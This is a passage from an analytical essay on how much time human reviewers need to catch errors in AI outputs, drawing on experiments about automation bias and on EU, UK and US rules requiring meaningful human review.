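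Some outputs and errors take longer to review than others, and an average curve can hide the ones that matter. Suppose nine in ten detectable errors are easy to see, with $k = 0.5$, while the tenth requires a slow search through the record, with $k = 0.05$. After ten minutes a reviewer has found 93% of all detectable errors but only 39% of the slow kind. If the slow kind are the errors that harm patients, ten minutes is too short, even though the curve has almost flattened. A trial should therefore plot each kind of error separately. Long and complicated outputs also need their own time limits, or reviewers need a total number of hours that they can divide among outputs as they see fit.

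The formula leaves out false alarms. A doctor who wrongly rejects a sound summary wastes time and may introduce a mistake. The best review time is shorter than the formula gives if longer reviews produce more false alarms, and longer if they let doctors dismiss unfounded suspicions. The seeded trial can settle this if the organisers also record how often doctors reject sound outputs.

The loss from a missed error, $L$, is usually the hardest number to estimate, but the best review time depends on it only weakly. In this example, doubling $L$ adds 2.3 minutes, whether it goes from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $10,000 to $20,000. Still, a clinic that knows only that a missed error costs between $200 and $20,000 will get answers from 2 to 17 minutes. It could narrow the range by tracing what happened to patients after a sample of past errors, including those that somebody corrected in time.

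## Is more time sufficient on its own?

Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to test the AI's output. They may instead spend it tidying the wording or rereading a summary they already believe. They may also be less inclined to look for errors once they have seen the AI's answer.

### Thirty minutes instead of ten

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. A company that had polluted the town's water was offering a settlement if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to accept or reject the offer and justify their decision in an essay, using seven documents that took different sides and varied in relevance and reliability. About half had 10 minutes and the rest 30. In a pilot without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average.

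Some participants could consult a chatbot that had access to all the documents, either in the first third of their time, throughout, or only in the last third. Others had no chatbot. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for inventions, repetition and writing errors. The average scores were:

| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Gain |
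|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, based on the published standard errors. The extra 20 minutes therefore raised scores by roughly 1.3 standard deviations among people who got the chatbot late and 1.0 among people who never had it. The gain was only 0.4 among people who had it throughout and 0.2 among people who had it at the start, and the 0.2 gain may be due to chance.

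Zhi and colleagues report that having the chatbot from the start helps people in a hurry but harms people with enough time. Their evidence for the harm is weak. With 30 minutes, people who began alone scored about a point higher, but none of the differences between the four groups was significant. The evidence is much stronger that the benefit of extra time depended on when people had the chatbot. Part of the 3.91-point gain also comes from very low scores in the 10-minute condition, because people there got the chatbot only for about the last three minutes and 38% of them made little or no use of it.

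People's behavior suggests why extra time helped some more than others. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout opened an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for people without it. Afterwards they could recall the main ideas of about two of the seven documents, compared with three. With the longer limit, the essays of people who got the chatbot late contained almost two more arguments that it had not supplied, but the essays of people who had it from the start contained almost no more. People did not seem to notice these differences, since the groups rated their own critical thinking almost equally.

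With 30 minutes, people who got late access to the chatbot and people who got no access both made about five valid arguments, but the essays written with late access were less one-sided. Eight people who had argued only against the settlement added about two arguments for it once they could use the chatbot.

These participants were writing with a language model, not reviewing a finished output. The researchers planted no errors, and in their own tests the chatbot never misreported a document, so we can't tell from the experiment how many errors people would have caught. Still, a reviewer who receives a finished draft is similar to someone who has the chatbot from the start. If the draft affects her the same way, she will open fewer records no matter how much time she has. But someone whose job is to find mistakes may read more suspiciously than someone who wants help with an essay.

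### Longer deliberation when more is at stake

A reviewer who cares more about the result might make better use of her time. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested this with 52 people who diagnosed an invented bone disease from images of virtual creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 images alone, then again with advice from an AI that was right about 28 of them. For 24 participants, the disease was mild, and they could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. For the other 28, it was life-threatening, and they could lose £4.50 if their accuracy fell below 90%.

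When using the AI, the high-stakes group took longer over each image but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. This increase was statistically significant, with a small to medium effect (r = 0.27). When participants had first been right and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 33% of the time under high stakes and 42% under low stakes. That difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

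Johnson concludes that people under high stakes deferred more to incorrect advice the longer they deliberated, but his estimates support a weaker claim. Under low stakes, each standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds that people kept a correct answer (odds ratio 3.09, 95% interval about 1.0 to 7.0). High stakes multiplied that ratio by 0.32 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.78), which brings it to about 1, meaning that longer deliberation made no difference. Both figures are very uncertain. Participants also chose how long to take, and they probably took longest over the images they found hardest.

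It is also unclear what the high stakes changed. The two groups rated the diagnoses as equally important, so the difference between them may have come from the 90% target, which was far above what the AI achieved.

Money had the opposite effect in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), in which 114 people tried to find the exit of a large maze with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. They accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them $0.50 than when it earned $0.01. This result probably differs from Johnson's because anyone willing to make the effort can verify an exit by tracing the path. Johnson's participants could download a tutorial with labelled examples, but they still had to judge each image by eye, and he suggests that the complexity of the images made it hard for them to verify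 their own answers. If this is right, higher stakes will help more when a doctor can open the patient's record than when the doctor has only the summary.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has already formed an opinion has something to compare the AI's answer with. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this protects people from wrong advice. In the study, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of the defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. One group rated each case first, then saw a supposed AI system's assessment and confirmed or changed their rating. The other group saw the AI's assessment first. In one case, the assessment contradicted the witness statements.

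In that case, 66.2% of people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. The gap shows how much harm the wrong assessment did, but not that judging first prevents it. Once the first group had seen the assessment, only 43.2% answered correctly. The corresponding figure for the group that saw it first was 34.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, the order again made almost no difference, with 31.3% and 29.5% getting all three misleading cases right.

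The AI's wrong assessment mostly made people unsure, and few adopted it. Of the 74 who judged first in the original experiment, 32 ended with the right answer and 10 with the AI's. The scale had only three levels, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". An organisation could let unsure reviewers pass a case to a colleague who has time for it. If the software offers only "approve" and "reject", an unsure reviewer will probably approve.

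Recording reviewers' first judgements also lets an organisation count how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's. Agudo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, an arrangement in which the AI gives a second opinion after the human decides, and an outside auditor or committee settles any disagreement.

The drawback is that the reviewer has to work on the case before she sees the draft. A doctor who wrote her own summary first would not need the AI's. She could instead answer one question about the riskiest item, such as why the metformin dose last changed, and then open the draft.

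### Pauses and prompts

Designers can also interrupt the habit of accepting whatever an AI suggests. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three ways of doing so. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some waited 30 seconds for it and were told on screen that the AI was processing the image. Others immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation.

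When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people accepted its choice 48% of the time with one of the three interruptions and 64% of the time without one. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with an interruption and 8% of the time without. People who had no AI found it 49% of the time, so the interruptions restored less than half of the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong.

Accuracy over all the meals rose by only one percentage point, although a gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions should have raised it by about five. People who thought harder about the AI's suggestions seem to have rejected some good ones too.

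The wait is meant to give people time to form their own guess. Buçinca and colleagues took the idea from Park and colleagues (2019), who found that people judged more accurately when an algorithm answered slowly. The three interruptions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that the wait worked better than a button that takes a second to press. People also need something useful to look at while they wait. Participants had the photograph in front of them, but a doctor who has to wait before approving a draft may have only the draft, and she may find a plausible sentence just as plausible after rereading it for 30 seconds.

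A prompt can help reviewers use their time better. The question "Which test result supports this dose change?" directs a doctor to the record, whereas she can answer "Have you checked this summary?" by just clicking "yes". Buçinca's experiment did not include prompts of either kind.

The people who gained most from the interruptions may also like them least. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by how much they enjoy demanding mental work, and report that the improvements held mostly for those who enjoy it, but their figures are less clear-cut. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29% in that group and from 9% to 26% in the other. The first group had a clear advantage only on the harder task of also choosing the best replacement. This group also trusted and liked the interruptions less than getting the answer at once.

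### Making a check cheaper

Despite many developers' hopes, most experiments have found that reviewers catch no more errors when the AI explains its answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is because reviewers weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it, so an explanation that takes as long to check as doing the task itself doesn't change their choice.

The study tested this with mazes of three sizes, each with four possible exits. The AI was right on 80% of them. It explained each answer by highlighting a path to the exit, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong. With the highlighting, people accepted fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but not in the small or medium ones. Replacing the path with written directions ("left, up, right") removed the benefit, because people had to follow the words step by step.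 In another version, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people tried this version.

Explanations from real AI systems are seldom as helpful as the highlighted path, which always exposed the mistake. A language model can support a wrong claim with a convincing argument. Moreover, a program that can recolour a path where it crosses a wall has already found the error, so it could reject the answer without a person. Human review is most useful when software can find the relevant evidence but cannot judge what it means. For the metformin summary, software could show the doctor that the record contains no blood test after the dose change and leave her to decide whether the stated reason is wrong.

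Links to the source can save a lot of time. In the earlier example, ten reviewers caught none of the 50 errors because they had 3.6 minutes per output and needed four to familiarise themselves with each case. If links cut that to one minute, the reviewers would have 2.6 minutes to evaluate each output and, on the same assumptions, would catch about 24 errors. Links have the same weakness as AI-written critiques, because a reviewer who follows only the links will miss whatever the draft left out.

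### Answering for accuracy

People who expect to justify their decisions have a reason to look for evidence. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer omission and commission errors if they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

The result did not fully carry over to professionals. In Mosier and colleagues' simulator study, airline pilots responded to a false fire warning, and telling them that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful by nature. Telling reviewers that they will be held accountable probably adds little if they already feel responsible or doubt that anyone will follow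 up.

What reviewers are held accountable for also matters. Cigna used scorecards to hold doctors accountable for speed, and the Polish job centres held counsellors accountable for disagreeing with the tool. Both practices give reviewers a reason to approve the tool's output. An employer who wants accuracy has to count both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, which requires finding out which decisions were wrong.

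### Planting errors on purpose

Airport software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray pictures of real bags, and shows the screener straight afterwards whether she caught a planted image. The airport can then measure her detection rate, and she sees far more weapons than passengers actually carry.

Seeing more targets may improve detection. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. They succeeded only by adding short practice periods in which targets were common and people got immediate feedback. Between these periods, when targets were rare and there was no feedback, people remained more willing to report a target.

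The ideal reviewer in the earlier illustration caught 10% of errors when 1% of outputs were wrong and 32% when 5% were. If 1,000 outputs contain ten real errors and her employer adds 42 outputs seeded with deliberate errors, about 5% of what she sees is wrong, so she should catch three of the real errors instead of one. She will also raise more false alarms, because she is more willing to object but no better at recognising errors. At five minutes each, the seeded outputs add three and a half hours of review.

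Seeding outputs with deliberate errors helps only if those errors resemble the real ones. If the planted errors are absurd doses, reviewers will get better at spotting absurd doses but may still approve a believable but wrong reason for a dose change. The software must also remove every seeded error before the output takes effect, including those the reviewer missed, because a summary with a planted mistake could otherwise reach a patient.

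### Breaks

Mackworth's observers missed more of the clock's double jumps after half an hour, but performance did not decline when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Rotating to another task could serve the same purpose with less lost working time, if that task is restful or at least different enough.

Breaks can lower a reviewer's detection rate if her workload stays the same. Suppose she spends six hours a day reviewing outputs at 9.6 minutes each, and her manager replaces one of those hours with breaks without reducing the number of outputs. She now has 8 minutes for each, and on the earlier curve her detection rate falls from 85% to 82%. The breaks are still worthwhile if they prevent fatigue that would have lowered the rate to 69%, but not if she wasn't tired. Breaks also don't help a reviewer who is alert but never opens the source.

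### A second reader

Two people may notice different errors, which is why many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Whether this works better than giving one person twice as long depends on how often the two people would miss the same errors.

On the curve used for the time budget, one reviewer finds 86% of the errors in ten minutes and 70% in five. Suppose two reviewers spend five minutes each. If they have the same blind spots, meaning errors they would never find however long they looked, together they find 86%, the same as the single reviewer with ten minutes. If their blind spots are unrelated, they find 91%. A second reviewer is therefore more useful if their training differs from the first reviewer's.

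The advantage of two reviewers disappears when each needs time to learn the case. If that takes four minutes, a single reviewer has six minutes left to check the output and finds 75% of the errors. Two reviewers have one minute left each and together find about 41%. Where sources take long to open, an organisation should give one reviewer enough time before adding a second.

The second reader must also work without seeing the first one's verdict. A colleague's approval can influence her just as an AI's answer can, and each reader may check less carefully because the other is there.

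### Paying for the measures

Most of these measures use up review time, and reviewers who are short of time will look for ways around them:

| Measure | Effect on review time | How reviewers can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Adds from a few seconds to a full assessment | Enter a standard answer, then copy the AI's |
| Forced pause | Adds the length of the pause | Do something else until it ends |
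| Specific prompt | Adds the time of the check it asks for | Paste in the same reply each time |
| Links to the source | Saves time on every check | Approve without opening them |
| Accountability for accuracy | Adds time, because people check more | Pass difficult cases to others |
| Seeded errors | Adds the time to review them | Learn to recognise them, or warn colleagues |
| Breaks | Reduces the hours available | Work through them to meet a target |
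| Second reader | Up to twice the time | Rely on the other reader |

Only the links reliably save time. They may also be the easiest measure to introduce, since they make the reviewer's work easier. Satisfaction surveys, like the software developers' rankings of review strategies, are a poor way to choose between the other measures, because Buçinca's participants did worst at catching the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted most.

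Seeded errors are the best protection against evasion because they reveal it. A doctor who pastes the same reply into every prompt will miss the planted errors that the prompts should have led her to. But if she misses them because she has two minutes per summary, the results are evidence that her workload is too heavy, and disciplining her for them will only encourage her to hunt for planted errors.

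An organisation with a fixed number of hours can start by making checks quicker and then use the time it saves. Suppose links to the record save the doctor one minute on each of her forty summaries. She could spend 20 of those 40 minutes making a half-minute first judgement on every case, 10 on two seeded summaries at five minutes each, and the last 10 on a break.

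## What do laws require about a reviewer's time?

Most laws on human review specify what kind of reviewer an organisation needs but not how long the review should take. They require someone with the authority to change a decision, the competence to judge it and, in some cases, a duty to look at more than the AI's output. Nobody can do all this in a second or two, so the laws imply a minimum time, but organisations have to work out what it is. Numerical limits, like the one on cytology slides, are rare.

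The main rules stood as follows in late 2026:

| Law | What it covers | Wording that bears on time | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | None, but regulators expect meaningful review | Since May 2018 |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI systems | Overseers need "necessary support" | From 2 December 2027 (uses such as hiring and credit) or 2 August 2028 (AI in regulated products) |
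| UK: GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Much the same decisions as the EU rule | "Meaningful human involvement" | Since 5 February 2026 |
| California: SB 1120 | Health insurers' decisions on medical necessity | A clinician must consider the patient's own circumstances | Since 1 January 2025 |
| California: rules on automated decision-making technology | Decisions on finance, housing, education, work and healthcare | The reviewer must "review and analyze" the output and other relevant information | From 1 January 2027 |

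### The GDPR and token reviews

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing credit. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person contest the decision and have a human look at it.

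According to 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid these restrictions by having an employee give every result token approval. Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. A hurried review is therefore not illegal in itself, but if it is superficial, the decision counts as automated and the organisation needs one of the three justifications.

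In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court looked at what happened in practice, where a low score almost always led to a refusal. The score can still be an automated decision when a bank employee signs each refusal, if she nearly always follows the score.

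The GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply, so a regulator can prove a breach without finding out what reviewers were thinking. In 2019 the ICO, the British regulator, took the view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019). Routine agreement is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger alongside records of working time. For example, if a team refused 1,000 applications in ten paid hours, and finding the key document takes a minute, then at least 400 of the refusals cannot have included that step.

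Regulators have an easier task when no human reviewed a decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly because software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. The fine suggests that ignoring Article 22 can be expensive, but it does not show how short a review has to be before it no longer counts as human review.

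Uber argued that its employees had been involved in deactivating several drivers' accounts, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal judged their involvement to be little more than symbolic. The court did not set a minimum time for human review.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act will impose duties on both the company that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

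Neither article mentions time. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to do the work, but no court has yet decided this. The duty concerning automation bias is also weaker than it sounds, because being aware of the bias does little on its own to prevent it. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed many of the errors planted in an AI's output.

The Act specifies a number of reviewers in only one case, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Two people who each glance at a match for two seconds could satisfy this wording, but they would hardly satisfy the requirement that oversight be effective.

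The developer's instructions could matter more than the law's general wording. The instructions must describe the measures for human oversight, and organisations must follow them when using the system. If a developer tested its product with reviewers who took six minutes per case, and put that figure in the instructions, a hospital that allowed one minute would be easier to hold to account. A regulator could compare the instructions with staffing records and with the logs that the hospital has to keep. But developers have a commercial reason to leave the figure out, because a product that needs six minutes of a doctor's time per case is harder to sell.

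### Guidance that does mention time

Regulators' guidance has been more specific than statutes. The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* in 2025 and issued final guidance that July. The guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The authority also warns that time constraints on an employee can affect the decision (Privacy-Web). During the consultation, respondents asked whether the guidance would be binding or advisory (PPC Land). Either way, the authority would have to base any fine on the GDPR itself, and the guidance indicates how it interprets that law.

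In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advises organisations to give reviewers enough time. How much they need depends on the judgement involved. For example, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver is breaking the law.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns this advice into questions an institution can answer: whether each reviewer has a maximum workload per shift, whether she is free of other tasks while reviewing, and whether the institution measures how many errors reviewers detect, plants anomalies to test them and checks a sample of past decisions, for example 10%. It also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and having two people independently review decisions with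 serious effects.

These items match the experimental evidence well, but the checklist is a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance. An institution could set its maximum at 2,000 cases per shift and still tick the box. The law firm DLA Piper considers the checklist also useful for companies preparing for the AI Act. If a company adopted it and then ignored its own maximum, a regulator could easily use that maximum as evidence.

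### Britain: a glance is not involvement

Britain has relaxed its rule on solely automated decisions while making the reviewer's role more explicit. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Such decisions are now generally lawful if the organisation informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards.

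The ICO's clearest statement on hurried review concerns recruitment. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter in its March 2026 report, describes a hiring manager whose software marks each candidate red, amber or green. She has been trained to review every score, but in practice she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though she clicked the button herself and had each candidate's answers available.

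One hiring process can therefore contain both kinds of decision. The manager reviewed the successful candidates critically but gave the rejected ones, who most needed a critical review, only a superficial one. An average review time would not show this difference. If the manager spends ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates and three seconds on each of 180 red ones, her average is just over a minute. A regulator would have to look at the times for rejections separately.

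Most of the employers in the ICO's investigation believed they were only using software to support human decisions, but they could not consistently show how they prevented managers with many applications from relying too heavily on the scores. Employers' own accounts are therefore poor evidence of how carefully people review outputs. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Such answers do not show how long the checks took.

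The American campaign group EPIC fears a loophole in which a person presses a button while the machine makes every meaningful decision. The ICO's reading is that the rules still apply when a person only presses a button, so the definition already covers EPIC's example. Such cases are hard to detect, especially where officials need not explain why they accept a recommendation, as at the Home Office.

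The ICO opened a consultation on its draft detailed guidance in March 2026, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. A statutory code of practice is also to come, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

The ICO also lets British employers automate their decisions openly if they decide that meaningful review costs too much. Reviewers would then spend time only on the decisions that people contest. In the earlier example, reviewing 1,000 outputs properly took 160 hours and caught about 42 of 50 errors. If 50 people contested their results, reviewing those with the same care would take eight hours. But if 15 of them had suffered an error, reviewers would correct about 13 errors and leave the other 37 uncorrected. Open automation could still be better than rubber-stamp review, since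 people would at least know that no human had assessed their case.

### California: doctors, insurers and employers

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, addresses the kind of review that ProPublica described at Cigna. Health insurers in the state may use AI or other software when they assess whether care is medically necessary, but only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny, delay or change care on those grounds. That person must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

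The law sets no minimum time for this review. Californian insurers must generally decide ordinary requests within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours. These deadlines protect patients from long waits, but an insurer with too few doctors can meet them only by shortening each review.

A regulator could prove a breach by checking which records a doctor opened before each denial and dividing her working hours by the number of denials. If the average were 1.2 seconds, as at Cigna, she could hardly argue that she had considered each patient's history. An average of two minutes would be harder to judge, because she might have read short files properly or skimmed long ones. The regulator would then need another doctor to review a sample of the cases.

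Other states have passed similar laws. Since October 2025, Maryland has required insurers' AI tools to take account of the individual patient. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. That would clearly rule out signing fifty unread claims at once, but the law also doesn't specify how long a review must take.

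California's privacy regulator has also written general rules for automated decision-making technology. They don't apply to a business that has "human involvement", which means that the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision (Faegre Drinker, 2025). According to Littler, a law firm that represents employers, even sophisticated AI tools fall entirely outside the rules if a company meets this test.

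The second requirement is easier to check than the British phrase "meaningful human involvement", because it requires an activity that can be observed. If a recruiter had both a score and a CV, and the log shows that she never opened the CV, she can hardly have analysed it. But the log cannot show whether a recruiter who opened the CV read it properly. Businesses and other commenters asked the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to clarify the concept, according to the agency's record of comments. Nobody will know how strictly the agency applies it until the duties begin in 2027.

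### Can the law demand what people cannot do?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveys 41 such policies and cites evidence that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight assigned to them. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice and cannot reliably tell the two apart. He concludes that requiring human oversight by law fails to prevent the harm that worried legislators. It also gives governments and vendors a reason to use a flawed algorithm they might otherwise have had to abandon, because they can point to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

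Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, influenced by targets that prioritised volume over accuracy. More time might have prevented some wrong demands. But the scheme also estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual income, which was not a lawful basis for such debts. Human review made this method look safer than it was, and the right remedy was to stop using it.

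The EDPS also cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow an AI's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. It is not clear that more review time would have changed this.

Green's premise is too strong if he means that people can never oversee AI well, because AI-supported reading found more cancers in the Swedish MASAI trial. Oversight works better when reviewers know the case, can check it easily and have time to do so. Green's argument is much more convincing against laws that require a human reviewer but don't address any of these conditions.

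In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. When the system fails, the person nearest to the accident takes the blame, despite having had little control over what went wrong, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone and that Uber's system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She had clearly neglected her job, but the case also shows how a company can design a tedious monitoring task that people predictably perform badly,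 and leave an employee to bear the worst consequences.

Elish's objection applies less directly to the laws in the table, because they mostly impose duties on organisations. Under the GDPR, the regulator fines the company, not the clerk who approved the result. But a named approver can still face dismissal, a malpractice claim or professional discipline, and where a law requires a physician to decide, every denial carries a physician's name. To limit this, the EDPS checklist recommends that institutions review the whole system after a failure instead of looking for a scapegoat.

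Green himself proposes one way to answer these objections without giving up human review. Agencies would have to justify using an algorithm at all, present evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both for public approval before they start. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the agencies. But reviewers often do better in a trial than at work, so an agency that tested them only once would probably overestimate how well they will do later.

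The other answer is to limit workloads by law. This protects reviewers as well as the public, since a doctor with a legal maximum of forty summaries can refuse the next one without proving that she is tired. A limit doesn't correct an unlawful calculation or give reviewers access to evidence they lack.

### Minutes, caseloads or caught errors

A law could regulate review time directly by setting a minimum time for each output, capping each reviewer's caseload or requiring a detection rate. British ministers could probably introduce some of these rules without a new act of Parliament, because Article 22D lets them specify by regulation which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

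A minimum of five minutes per output would rule out approvals in seconds, and a regulator could check it from timestamps. Reviewers could evade it by opening ten outputs at once and reading their email. The regulator could detect this because the recorded times would add up to more than the length of the shift, but could not detect a reviewer who opens one output and waits. Even so, a minimum would remove much of the employer's reason to encourage superficial reviews, because the employer would have to pay for the five minutes anyway.

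The bigger problem is that no single minimum suits every case. A five-minute minimum would be far too long for a reporter who has just written the story. A reviewer who needs four minutes to learn the case would have one minute left to find errors, and would catch about 23% of them on the curve used earlier. Employers would also be tempted to treat the minimum as the normal time.

A caseload cap lets reviewers move time from easy cases to hard ones. If they review for six hours a day, a limit of 40 outputs gives them an average of nine minutes per output, enough to catch 84% of errors on the same curve. An employer could comply with the cap and still fill three of those hours with other work, leaving four and a half minutes per output, enough to catch 67%. The employer could also combine several cases into one output, or count a batch of 50 claims as a single decision. A cap therefore needs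 a definition of a case and a record of the hours spent on review, and it should give credit for difficult cases, though even then a reviewer could rush through all 40 outputs.

Requiring reviewers to catch, say, 80% of deliberately planted errors comes closest to the law's purpose. Organisations could meet the standard with more time, better links to the source or fewer cases, and the test would expose a reviewer who lets the required time pass without checking. But organisations would have strong reasons to cheat. They could plant obvious errors, warn reviewers about the test or give them a light workload that day. An independent tester should therefore choose the errors and insert them into ordinary work without notice. The rule would also need a limit on false alarms.

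Small tests are also unreliable. If the pass mark is 80%, a team that catches 70% of errors on average has a 38% chance of passing a test with ten seeded errors, but only about a 2% chance with 100. A large insurer could easily run the larger test, but a clinic with three doctors might need months.

If the law required each reviewer to reach 80%, it would recreate Elish's problem, because an employer could overload its staff and then dismiss those who failed. The requirement should apply to the organisation's review process as a whole. A legislator could then combine it with a cap on caseloads. Each organisation could set its own cap, as long as its reviewers still pass the test at that caseload, and organisations that cannot run the test would face a low fixed limit.
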